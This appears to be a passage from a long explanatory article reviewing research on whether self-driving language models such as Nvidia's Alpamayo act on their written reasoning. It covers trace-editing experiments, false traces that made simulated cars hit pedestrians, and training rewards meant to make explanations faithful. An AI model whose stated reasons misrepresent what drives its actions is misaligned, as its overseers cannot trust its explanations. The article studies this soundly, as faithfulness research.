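### Five edits to the reason

For the first experiment, the researchers left the images alone and edited the model's own reasoning in five ways before it planned the path.

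| Edit | What takes the place of the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | A sentence about a toll gate turning green disappears |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks of the same length | A sentence about keeping to the lane becomes rows of dots |
| Swap | The decision sentence from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating behind another vehicle |
| Mistake | A rewrite by a language model, with a different decision | "Nudge left" for a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" for a truck on the left |
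| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes a clear road and no need to stop |

Deleting the reason or replacing it with filler tests whether the model needs a reason there. The other three edits test whether the path depends on which decision the reason states. To check that an edit had changed the decision, the researchers used a separate language model to classify each decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and direction (left, straight or right).

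With the paraphrase control described earlier, an edit's effect in a scene is:

effect = distance(edited path, original path) − distance(paraphrased path, original path)

The distance between two paths is the average gap between their matching points. When a rewrite gave Alpamayo 1.5 a different decision (the "mistake" edit), the path moved an average of 0.639 metres further than it did with a paraphrase. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so changing the decision had about 19 per cent of the effect of removing the images. At the final point of the path, the shifts were 2.09 metres for the changed decision and 9.26 metres for the blanked cameras, or 23 per cent.

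The table gives the average effect of every edit in metres.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia's data | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's data | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
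| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's data | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text where their reasoning usually goes, but what that text recommends has much less effect on their planned paths. Reversing AutoVLA's stated decision with a template moved its path by less than 2 cm on DriveLM, while deleting the reason moved it by 45 cm. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

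Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of decision moved its path by roughly half a metre or more, but deleting the reason moved it barely more than paraphrasing it did. So the text can influence the path, but without it the model plans much the same path from the images and the car's past motion. The reason has a visible effect mainly when researchers replace it with one that conflicts with the scene.

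Alpamayo 1's results are harder to interpret. Rewriting its decision to contradict the original moved its path by 0.483 metres, but substituting a contradictory decision from another scene moved it by only 0.070 metres. The rewrites tend to keep objects that are in the scene, such as the truck, while a decision from another scene may mention a vehicle that isn't there. The model may give less weight to a sentence that doesn't fit the images, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

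The comparison between the model families isn't quite even. The edits replaced the whole trace in the Alpamayo models, but only the passage justifying the action in AutoVLA and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. The rest of the reasoning in these two models, including ORION's recommendation, still supported the original plan, so they could be expected to change their plans less.

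### How much is 0.639 metres?

Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison because it removes the lane lines, the bends and all the other traffic at once, whereas an edited trace changes one decision. Even a model that followed its traces perfectly might score well below 100 per cent, so a score of 19 per cent doesn't mean that the trace supplies 19 per cent of the decision.

A more natural comparison is with how far the path would move if the model followed the new sentence. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second plans to brake steadily and stop after 25 metres. If the trace is edited from braking to keeping speed and the model follows it, the new path ends 64 metres down the road, and the two paths are about 13.5 metres apart on average. An effect of 0.639 metres is about a twentieth of that. But if the edit changes a half-metre nudge to the left into the same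 nudge to the right, following it would move the path by a metre at most, and 0.639 metres would be most of that distance.

The published averages combine these cases. The 2.09-metre shift at the end of the path is too large to come from small nudges alone, so speed changes or larger steering movements probably contributed. Alpamayo 1.5 might partly follow an edited decision in most scenes, or follow it completely in a few and ignore it in the rest. Separate results for stops, nudges and turns would show which.

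The KAIST measure also ignores the direction of the change. If the new sentence called for braking and the car swerved instead, the swerve would still count as an effect. *VLADriveBench*, which a team at Uber published in June 2026, accounts for direction by measuring whether the planned path gets shorter when the trace calls for stopping and longer when it calls for speeding up.

The Uber team used CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated streets. On an empty street with a green light, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's trace with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car in the lane. The plan for the next two seconds became 0.39 metres shorter. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. All three changes were in the direction the sentences implied, and they were too consistent across repeated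 runs to be chance.

These shifts are small, but a car replans many times as it drives. Modest effects on single plans, like those in the KAIST study, can therefore add up to a large effect on the drive. When the researchers inserted the sentence about the stationary car at every step, the simulated car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Inserting the sentence about accelerating made no clear difference over the same period.

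Alpamayo 1 responded in the same directions but more weakly. The sentence about the stationary car shortened its plan by 0.07 metres and the one about the pedestrian by 0.04 metres. The Uber team describes Alpamayo 1's responses as three to five times weaker than those of Alpamayo 1.5, though their braking figures imply six to eight times. Both studies found a stronger link between the stated reason and the plan in the newer model. Reinforcement learning may be the cause, but the two models also differ in other ways.

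In another Uber test, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a quiet suburban route in all four attempts while writing traces about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced those traces with the sentence about accelerating, it finished the route every time. This is good evidence that Alpamayo's driving can be affected by its own traces as well as by sentences that researchers write for it.

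The main weakness of the Uber study is its use of a simulator. Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real video, so the model may get less information from the unfamiliar graphics and rely more on the text. The Uber team therefore treats its effect sizes as upper limits. The KAIST group used real driving data and still found that changing the decision changed the path, so the simulator can't explain the whole effect.

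### Should the path follow a false reason?

In both studies, the strongest tests gave the model a wrong reason. A safe planner should brake for a pedestrian on the crossing even if the reasoning trace describes the road as clear. A small effect in the KAIST study may therefore partly reflect good driving.

The Uber team tested this by putting obstacles on the simulated road while inserting the sentence about a clear road. When Alpamayo 1.5 used its own traces, it stopped for the obstacle every time.

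| Obstacle | Crashes with the false trace |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false sentence had no effect when the obstacle was large and obvious, but it overrode the images when the obstacle was a pedestrian. Four runs per obstacle are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Still, the pattern suggests that the relative influence of text and images varies from scene to scene, so no single percentage can describe how closely Alpamayo follows its traces.

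A stated reason can correctly explain a plan even if writing it had no effect on the plan. Suppose Alpamayo writes "stop for the stationary car" but would have stopped whatever it wrote. The stationary car may well have caused the stop. If so, the sentence would give the real cause, just as a driver can truthfully explain afterwards why she braked.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "weakly coupled" to the behaviour. For Alpamayo 1.5, their edits support this in the sense that the model can usually plan much the same path without the trace. The edits don't show that the causes named in its traces are wrong, because none of the five was designed to change the cause while keeping the decision.

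### A study that found no influence at all

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reached a much stronger negative conclusion, describing the reasoning as "functionally decorative" for the car's actions. The researchers took a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light and gave five incompatible traces to Alpamayo 1.5: a warning about a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and instructions to brake hard for a red light, accelerate, turn left and turn right. The five planned paths were nearly identical.

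This experiment used a single scene, and the researchers judged the result by looking at plotted paths. The scene was a clear road with a green light, where the images and the car's motion leave little doubt about what to do. The benchmark supplies images from four moments over 1.5 seconds, while Nvidia designed Alpamayo 1 for four frames over 0.4 seconds, so the input may have been unlike the model's training data.

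Oddly, the paths stayed together even when the researchers hid both the images and the past motion, leaving the trace as the only information about the scene. This could happen because the model had learned to ignore its traces or because its planner never received the new text. Two other groups did move Alpamayo 1.5's path by changing its trace, one of them across hundreds of real scenes, so the second explanation seems at least as likely. Chembu and colleagues did find that the trace had some influence on the path in another driving model, OpenREAD, once they hid the images.

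As of early December 2026, Nvidia does not seem to have replied to the KAIST study, and nobody seems to have repeated its experiments. The Uber study, which came first, is the closest thing to a replication of the edits, and it supports the KAIST result for ORION. Shuffling the words of a trace that made ORION brake left the effect almost unchanged, and replacing the trace with repetitions of the word "depicts" made the car brake nearly twice as hard.

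### Erasing the stated cause

The second KAIST experiment comes closer to testing causation. The researchers edited the camera images to erase the object the model had named in its reason, then had the model write a new reason and plan a new path.

Software first identified the object named in the sentence, such as "the stopped truck", and located it in the images. Another program traced its outline through every frame and every camera in which it appeared, and people corrected the outlines by hand. To choose a method for filling the gap left by the object, the researchers had five people rate edited clips from three image-editing programs. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It also removes shadows and reflections, which matters because a model might infer a missing car from the red glow of its tail lights. The researchers discarded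 any scene where such traces remained.

This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reason never treated the missing object as still present or relevant. This is encouraging for Nvidia, because models that had only memorised common patterns of reasoning would sometimes have kept mentioning a truck that was no longer there.

Chance could explain part of the change, because Alpamayo's reasons vary even when the scene doesn't. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo 1 three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random numbers. For 88 of the clips, the three explanations were not all the same. But random variation would sometimes produce a reason that mentions the same object again, so it can't easily explain why the object is missing from every new reason.

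The paths were less reliable. In one KAIST example, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The stated decision reversed, but the path stayed almost the same.

The truck may have had no influence on the original path. The path may also never have contained a real nudge, in which case the original sentence was wrong about both the manoeuvre and its cause. Or something else on the road could have been enough to produce the same path, as in the earlier case of the stopped car and the red light.

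The researchers left the car's past motion unchanged, which is a further complication. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images would still leave the model with a record of the car slowing down. The model might then continue to slow, even if the pedestrian had been the real reason for braking.

Manalu and colleagues checked all the new paths against the new reasons by hand, but they report only that the two "can disagree", not how often. They also don't report how far the path moved, on average, when the stated cause was removed. That figure would be the most useful for judging the explanations. If removing the stated object usually changed the path, and removing another object of similar size usually didn't, the causes given in the traces would be real even if the sentences themselves had little influence on the path. The published experiment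 shows that the models' reasons depend on the objects in the images, and that a reason can change without the path changing to match.

Mayumu and colleagues changed the images more crudely, by blurring the front camera and covering a tenth of its view. In 38 of 265 runs, the path changed while the trace stayed identical. They call these "silent failures", because anyone reading only the trace would miss the change. The term is a little harsh, since "keep lane" can correctly describe many slightly different paths.

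### Left, right and the bend in the road

In the third KAIST experiment, the researchers took the scenes where a model's reason called for moving left or right and, without editing anything, checked which side the model's planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Share | Gap between typical "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
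| AutoVLA, Nvidia's data | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's data | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's data | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The last column compares the median sideways positions of the end points. For the Alpamayo models, the trace predicted which side the path ended on about as well as chance. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction gives "almost no information" about where the path goes. This result is striking, but it is less secure than the study's other results.

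Alpamayo's traces often describe small movements within a lane, but the test measures where the car ends up. *Drive the Thoughts* identifies this as a general difficulty in checking traces against paths, because a trace describes movement relative to the scene and a path is only a list of positions. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might nudge half a metre to the left to pass some cones. If the road bends gently to the right, with a radius of one kilometre, the bend alone carries the car about 2 metres to the right over the 64 metres of the plan. The path then ends about 1.5 metres to the right of where the car was initially pointing, so the test counts a correctly executed nudge as a contradiction.

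The problem also occurs on straight roads. If the car is pointing one degree to the right of the road when it starts planning, a path that follows the road ends 1.1 metres to the left of the line the car was pointing along. A car that nudges and returns to the centre of the lane within 6.4 seconds may end on either side of that line.

A model that carries out every nudge it describes will still score close to 50 per cent if bends and small angles are usually larger than the nudges and unrelated to their direction. A score of 46 per cent therefore can't distinguish such a model from one whose path is unrelated to its words.

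The 0.01-metre gap is slightly stronger evidence against Alpamayo 1.5. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so if every nudge were half a metre, the typical "left" and "right" paths should end about a metre apart. But if the 155 scenes split fairly evenly, each group has fewer than 80, and a one-metre difference could easily disappear by chance if the end points are spread over several metres.

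AutoVLA's high score is also less impressive than it appears. The 7-metre gap between its "left" and "right" paths suggests that many of them are turns at junctions, where a bend in the road matters much less. On Nvidia's data, AutoVLA named a direction in less than half as many scenes as Alpamayo 1.5, perhaps because it rarely mentions nudges. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either affecting the other.

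The edits suggest that something like this is happening. AutoVLA's path usually agrees with its stated direction, but changing the stated decision has little effect on the path. The Uber team found the same in ORION. Its text and speed agreed more often than Alpamayo 1.5's in most situations, even though the meaning of the text didn't control the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* treats agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

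Low agreement can also be misleading. When Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car in the Uber tests, agreement between its text and its speed fell to 13 per cent at medium range. The Uber team attributes such drops to timing. The model had braked early and was already crawling while its traces still called for slowing down.

The results for Alpamayo 1 show most clearly how much the answer depends on the measure. Mayumu and colleagues also compared its traces with its paths on Nvidia's public data. They found that stated nudges matched the path 100 per cent of the time, while the KAIST study found a 49 per cent match for stated directions. Mayumu and colleagues published their rules for stops, slowing and turns, but not for nudges, and the perfect score suggests that their rule for nudges was easy to satisfy.

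Their results were worse for changes of speed. Only 62.1 per cent of stated stops and 69.0 per cent of stated decelerations matched the path. They counted a stop only if the car's speed was below half a metre per second at the end of the plan. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it would fail this test even if it was braking as its trace described. Some mismatches are probably real, because almost a third of the stated decelerations also failed, and the rule for those doesn't require the car to stop.

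The KAIST group could largely remove the effect of bends in the road using plans it has already produced. When an edit changes "nudge left" to "nudge right", the model plans one path for each version of the trace, with the same road and the same random numbers. The bend affects both paths almost equally, so the size and direction of the sideways gap between them would show whether the car moves towards the side given in its trace.

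## Can training make the stated reasons more faithful?

Nvidia's consistency reward checks whether the manoeuvre in a trace matches the path, but doesn't check the stated cause. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a July 2026 study led by Matthew Foutter and Matteo Cercola, tested a reward that covers the whole explanation, from the planner's description of the image to the path it plans. Most of the researchers work at Stanford University. Marco Pavone, one of the senior authors, works at both Stanford and Nvidia and also helped develop Alpamayo.

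### Better paths without better reasons

The researchers first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already improves Alpamayo's reasons. They ran the model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples from Nvidia's public validation data. An annotator looked at the camera image and the two traces, then judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

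Reinforcement learning improved the sideways position most reliably in scenes where it had also improved the trace. But it often improved the position when neither trace fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the older trace. When the two traces were of similar quality, the gains in position along the road were about the same whether or not the traces fitted the scene. The older version did better only where one poor trace had replaced another.

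The researchers call the link between reasons and paths "inconclusive", which seems right. They divided the 200 samples into six categories, or about 33 per category, and they report how often each version won but not by how much. If the path improved and the reason didn't change, the reason may still have influenced the path. For example, both versions might write "stop for the red light", and the newer one might stop in a better place, which the sentence doesn't specify. The cases in which the trace got worse and the path got better are stronger evidence that the reason played no part, though the planner could still have followed the decision in the trace and ignored a mistaken detail.

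The paper also doesn't specify whether the older version was Alpamayo 1 or an unreleased stage of Alpamayo 1.5. If it was Alpamayo 1, some of the differences could come from the new backbone rather than reinforcement learning.

### What a faithful trace would have to do

For their own experiments, the researchers trained a separate planner. It writes a longer trace than Alpamayo, with a description of the scene, a justification, and a pair of driving decisions from a list much like Nvidia's. It then writes a path of 24 points covering six seconds. The researchers would call such a planner *mechanistically faithful* if it worked as a chain:

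image → scene description → justification → decisions → path

Each part may depend only on the part before it. The definition rests on intervention: if someone overwrites one part, everything after it must change as though the planner had written the new text itself. For the decisions, this means:

P(path | image, decision changed to "turn right") = P(path | "turn right")

The image doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the definition. If the planner has written "lane keeping" on a straight road, changing this to "turn right" must produce a right turn, and the planner must not be able to recover its original plan from the image. The definition therefore rules out the direct connection from scene to path that Alpamayo has.

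No practical planner could achieve full mechanistic faithfulness, because the text leaves out distances that the path needs. The researchers' own planner can use the image when it generates the path. Full faithfulness would also be dangerous, because a planner whose trace wrongly described the road as clear would have to drive on. Alpamayo 1.5 drove on in most of the Uber team's tests with a pedestrian and a false trace. A more sensible requirement would let the image determine the details of the path and override a dangerous trace, but a different stated decision should still produce a different manoeuvre in ordinary cases.

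### Five checks that a made-up reason can pass

The researchers consider interventions impractical to build into training, so they use a weaker test that needs only the planner's finished output. It consists of five yes-or-no checks:

| Parts compared | What the check asks |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | Are the things described really there? |
| Scene description and justification | Does the scene support the justification? |
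| Justification and decisions | Do the decisions follow from the justification? |
| Decisions and path | Does the path carry out the decisions? |
| Justification and path | Does the path do what the justification claims? |

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. The last check rules out paths that fit the decision but not the justification. For example, slowing slightly might fit the decision "yield" but not a justification that calls for hard braking.

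The researchers argue that passing the checks is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness. In a faithful planner, each part comes from the one before, so a mismatch means that this link has failed somewhere. They also point out that passing isn't sufficient. A planner could work out its path directly from the image and separately write a trace that matches. For example, a planner that stops because the car in front has stopped can pass every check even if its trace instead cites a red light that is also there.

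The argument for necessity also has a gap, because it assumes that each step of a faithful planner follows sensibly from the previous one. The driver who mistook a litter bin for a dog gave her real reason for braking, but her description of the scene would fail the first check. Training a planner to pass the checks therefore discourages both invented reasons and faithful reports of mistakes.

### How Pinocchio learned to grade explanations

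To use the checks as a reward, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio. They started from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba and trained it to estimate the probability that two parts of an output are consistent.

Its training data came from 40,000 outputs in four equal groups. The first group contained explanations that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives, and the second contained the planner's own outputs after imitation training. For the third, the researchers replaced one part of each explanation with the corresponding part from another drive. For the fourth, they had Gemini insert one contradiction into each explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled all the outputs, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed.

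Four people labelled 100 of the outputs so that the researchers could validate Gemini's judgments. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. These figures look better than they are, because two judges who usually answer "consistent" will often agree by chance. The researchers therefore also report kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

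Observed agreement on whether the scene supports the justification was 0.868, and kappa was 0.523, which implies chance agreement of about 0.72. The human annotators agreed with each other about as well, with an average kappa of 0.526. The difficulty seems to come mostly from the question itself, since people also disagree on the answer.

The labels for this check also don't quite match its definition. The researchers define it as a comparison between the justification and the written scene description, but they told Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. The labels therefore don't measure whether the justification follows from the description, which is one of the links in the chain.

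Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against the labels, which gives consistent and inconsistent cases equal weight, was 87 per cent on 250 cases held back from training. Pinocchio was least accurate on the two checks that involve the scene.

The researchers then used Pinocchio in reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = −path error + sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities + format score

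The format score is 1 for a properly laid out answer and −10 otherwise. If Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, its part of the reward is about −0.5. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, that part drops to about −5.0. A single clear inconsistency therefore lowers the planner's reward as much as another 4.5 metres of average path error would.

### Results on German roads

The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones. For comparison, they trained other versions with different rewards, all starting from the same imitation-trained planner. Gemini ran the five checks on the results. The table includes two of the individual checks.

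| Reward | Path error | Scene fits image | Path fits justification | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Model judge | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio and path accuracy | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |
| Reasoning makes the path more likely | 5.55 m | 45.7% | 38.0% | 25.0% |
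| Own reasoning beats substituted reasoning | 4.20 m | 55.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |

Rewarding path accuracy alone raised overall consistency by almost 16 percentage points, although this reward doesn't grade the explanation. The scene descriptions hardly improved, so the gain probably came from the paths moving closer to the human driving that the explanations already described.

The model judge is a language model that compares the planner's output with a reference answer, using the scoring instructions from Nvidia's reasoning reward. Pinocchio beat it by 3.9 points in Germany and by 2.4 points on a separate set of American scenes. The planner trained with the judge described scenes more accurately, but the one trained with Pinocchio planned paths that fitted its explanations better. With Pinocchio, the average path error was 15.5 centimetres, or 3.7 per cent, higher than with the path-only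 reward.

Pinocchio's small lead over the model judge is hard to trust because Pinocchio learned from Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini then graded the planner that Pinocchio had trained. The model judge's reference answers also came from Gemini, but its scores didn't, so it had less of this advantage. The 18-point gain over the path-only reward is more convincing, particularly because training with the model judge produced most of that gain without using Gemini's verdicts.

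Training could also make the justifications vaguer, because the researchers told Gemini to accept one that makes no specific claim about the car's motion. "The road ahead requires care" would pass with almost any path, whereas Nvidia's rule gives such a trace a score of 0. The planner still has to choose decisions from the fixed list and match them to its path, which limits how much it can gain by being vague. The researchers don't report whether its justifications became less specific during training.

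The last two rewards in the table come closer to testing whether the path depends on the reasoning. One gives the planner credit when its reasoning makes its own path more probable than the image alone does. The other replaces the reasoning with text for a different manoeuvre:

reward = tanh(10 × [P(path | image, own reasoning) − P(path | image, substituted reasoning)])

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the path has a probability of 0.6 with the planner's own reasoning and 0.5 with the substitute, the reward is 0.76. If the substitution makes no difference, the reward is 0.

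The first reward slightly lowered overall consistency, from 27.7 to 25.0 per cent. The second raised it to 43.9 per cent, about the same as rewarding path accuracy alone. Neither result shows whether the reasoning influenced the path more. A planner can closely follow reasoning that misdescribes the scene, and would then fail Gemini's checks. Finding out which planner's path depends most on its trace would require editing the finished planners' traces, as the KAIST group did with Alpamayo, but the researchers report no such test. The rise to 61.4 per cent is therefore good evidence that training can make explanations more accurate and coherent, but not that it made the path depend on them.

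### Sixty-six inserted hazards

The researchers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare and dangerous situations. For 66 of the German scenes, they used Gemini to paint a hazard into each front-camera image, such as a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's responses to the edited and original images. A trace succeeded if it mentioned the hazard and included a sensible reaction, and a path succeeded if it changed appropriately for the hazard. A stricter overall score required the trace and the path to be consistent with each other and with the hazard.

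The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Planner | Trace responds | Path responds | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained with model judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained on path accuracy | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

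(Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes but not 66, so Gemini probably couldn't score one of them.)

The study's abstract describes the overall result as a 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness over Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is only two scenes. If both planners had a true success rate of 6 per cent, a gap of two or more scenes would appear by chance more often than not. The new planner's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, against 10 for Alpamayo's, which is better evidence that the new planner reacts to hazards more often. But its traces responded to the hazard about as often as Alpamayo's did.

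The results also give little evidence that the right reason produced the right path. The new planner had 12 good traces and 21 good paths across 66 scenes. If these were independent, about four scenes would have had both, and the planner had five overall successes. The true overlap could be somewhat higher, since the overall score was stricter than having both, but the results would look much the same if the planner wrote its traces and planned its paths separately.

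The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. Alpamayo uses sixteen images from four cameras, and the researchers describe adding the hazard to a single front-camera image but don't say what they did with the other fifteen. If they left those unchanged, most of Alpamayo's input showed no hazard. None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images. The researchers treat the scores as a rough indication, not a measure of driving ability.

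In one example, the researchers inserted a cyclist into the road. The planner trained on path accuracy generated a trace that called for slowing down, but its path sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 generated a trace that described yielding, and its path steered without slowing. The planner trained with Pinocchio generated a trace that cited the cyclist as the reason, and its path braked. In another example, with a cyclist at the right of a junction, both of the researchers' planners slowed down, but the one trained with Pinocchio moved away from the cyclist while the one trained on path accuracy moved closer.

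These examples illustrate a mismatch between words and motion, but they don't show why the Pinocchio planner braked. The planner's input included the image of the cyclist, so the braking could have come from the image rather than the trace. A test that removes the cyclist from the trace but keeps it in the image would help settle this.

### When rewarding the words changes the wrong thing

Training on explanations can change a model's decisions without teaching it what those decisions should depend on. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small vision-language models on videos of road accidents. They trained one version of each model to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed, and another to choose without explaining first.

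The explanations made the models more cautious. A Qwen model with three billion parameters chose to stop in 45.7 per cent of the cases that called for it, up from 21.7 per cent. But it correctly kept its speed less often, and on ordinary videos with no accident it chose to stop or slow down 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the version without explanations.

Oh and Lee then hid different parts of the videos to see what the decisions depended on. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause of the accident was hidden. The Qwen model trained on explanations changed its decision in 52.4 per cent of cases when the cause was hidden, 54.6 per cent when an irrelevant object was hidden and 51.9 per cent when a patch of background was hidden. Reinforcement learning made little difference to this pattern.

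A model that changes half of its decisions when it loses a patch of background is unstable, and this instability could hide some sensitivity to the real cause. The models were also much smaller than Alpamayo and had only three actions to choose from. Still, the study is a warning for anyone who rewards explanations. The text affected the models' decisions mostly by making them more cautious in general, even though each explanation named a specific cause.

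Tying the text more tightly to recorded driving may cause a different problem. Chembu and colleagues tested driving models on cause and effect in a scene, such as whether a parked van affects the car. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason2, the general model on which Nvidia built it. Among the four driving models that could be compared with a similar general model, accuracy fell most where the training reward linked reasoning to familiar recorded paths, and least where it graded answers separately.

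This is weak evidence that the reward caused the loss. Random guessing would score 45.8 per cent, so Alpamayo's lower score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format, especially as the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. Nvidia also hasn't published the rewards it used for Alpamayo 1.5. But the concern is reasonable, because a model rewarded for matching one recorded path gets little practice at predicting what would happen if the scene were different.

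### Making the path answer to the text

A different approach is to use the text in planning. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this at Nvidia in *Counterfactual VLA*, with a model similar in size and design to Alpamayo. The model first writes a timed list of meta-actions, such as accelerating for two seconds and then keeping its speed. If a pedestrian is crossing, for example, it can then criticise this plan in words and write a corrected list before it plans the path.

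To create training examples, the researchers looked for scenes where the model planned a poor path when given its own meta-actions but a better one when given the human driver's. They then used a larger model to generate an explanation of what was wrong with the original plan. This focuses training on scenes where changing the text would improve the driving.

The experiments provide strong evidence that the path depends on the meta-actions. When the researchers replaced the meta-actions of an earlier version of the model with the human driver's, the error of its best path out of six fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres. The error would not have fallen if the planner had ignored the text.

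The evidence that the written criticism helps is weaker. The error of the full model's best path was 0.765 metres, and it rose only to 0.790 when the researchers stopped the model from criticising its plans. About two thirds of the improvement over the earlier version therefore didn't require a written criticism. Averaged over all six paths, the error was higher with criticism (1.56 metres) than without it (1.49). When the researchers forced the model to criticise every plan, it often made good plans worse, and the error of its best path rose to 0.93 metres.

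Bad criticism led to worse meta-actions and paths, so the criticism can influence the driving. But Peng and colleagues didn't test whether changing only the stated cause would change the correction. The larger model that wrote the training examples knew what the human driver had done, so these criticisms are again an observer's account of what went wrong.

A check while driving can also strengthen the link without further training. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot checks candidate actions against its written plan and discards those that don't match. Alpamayo could do something similar, since it can generate several paths for one trace. The stated decision would then affect which path the car takes, as long as the candidates include different manoeuvres. But this wouldn't make the stated cause more accurate, and if the decision were wrong, the check could discard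 the safe path.

Researchers can't reward a model for naming the right cause unless they know what it would have done without that cause. Hase and Potts (2026) train language models this way in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. One model answers a question that includes a hint, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the hint. The first model earns a reward when the prediction is correct, so its reasoning has to mention the hint if the hint changed its answer and avoid citing it as a cause if it didn't.

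The training raised a score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points, but by only 2 points when the changes to the questions were more varied. It also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

A driving version of the method would erase the cones from the construction clip and run the planner again. A second model would read the original trace, which cites the cones, and predict that the car no longer nudges left. If the car still nudged left, the trace would lose its reward, however well it described the original scene. Pinocchio can't catch this kind of error because it examines only one version of the scene. The method would need many convincingly edited videos. The 2-point gain also suggests that a planner might learn to report the kinds of causes that researchers remove in training without becoming much more faithful about others.

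## Would a car on the road give these explanations?

The experiments described so far ran Alpamayo on research computers. Whether someone's own car would write such sentences depends on which network it runs, and Nvidia has given different impressions of which one that is.

At CES in January, Huang introduced a video of a car driving itself through San Francisco. He said that the system "reasons about what action it is about to take" (Nvidia, 2026). The trade site EVMagz also quotes him as saying that the car gives "the reason by which it came about that action". Huang then announced that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first passenger car featuring Alpamayo.

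In a written statement that month, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*, Nvidia described the models as teachers that would not run directly in the vehicle. Nvidia's August fact sheet calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes" and lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among common mistakes. The speech is consistent with these written statements only if a car "featuring Alpamayo" is one whose smaller network learned from Alpamayo. Such a car would give explanations only if the smaller network had also learned to generate them.

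The larger models are too big for a car's computer. In Nvidia's test with seven cameras, Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 76 gigabytes of memory, and DRIVE AGX Thor, Nvidia's newest car computer, has 64. Engineers could make the model fit by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but the computer would still need time to read about 17 gigabytes of parameters for each word the model writes.

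### How a teacher trains a student

The fact sheet names two ways to train a small student model from a large teacher, "output or feature supervision".

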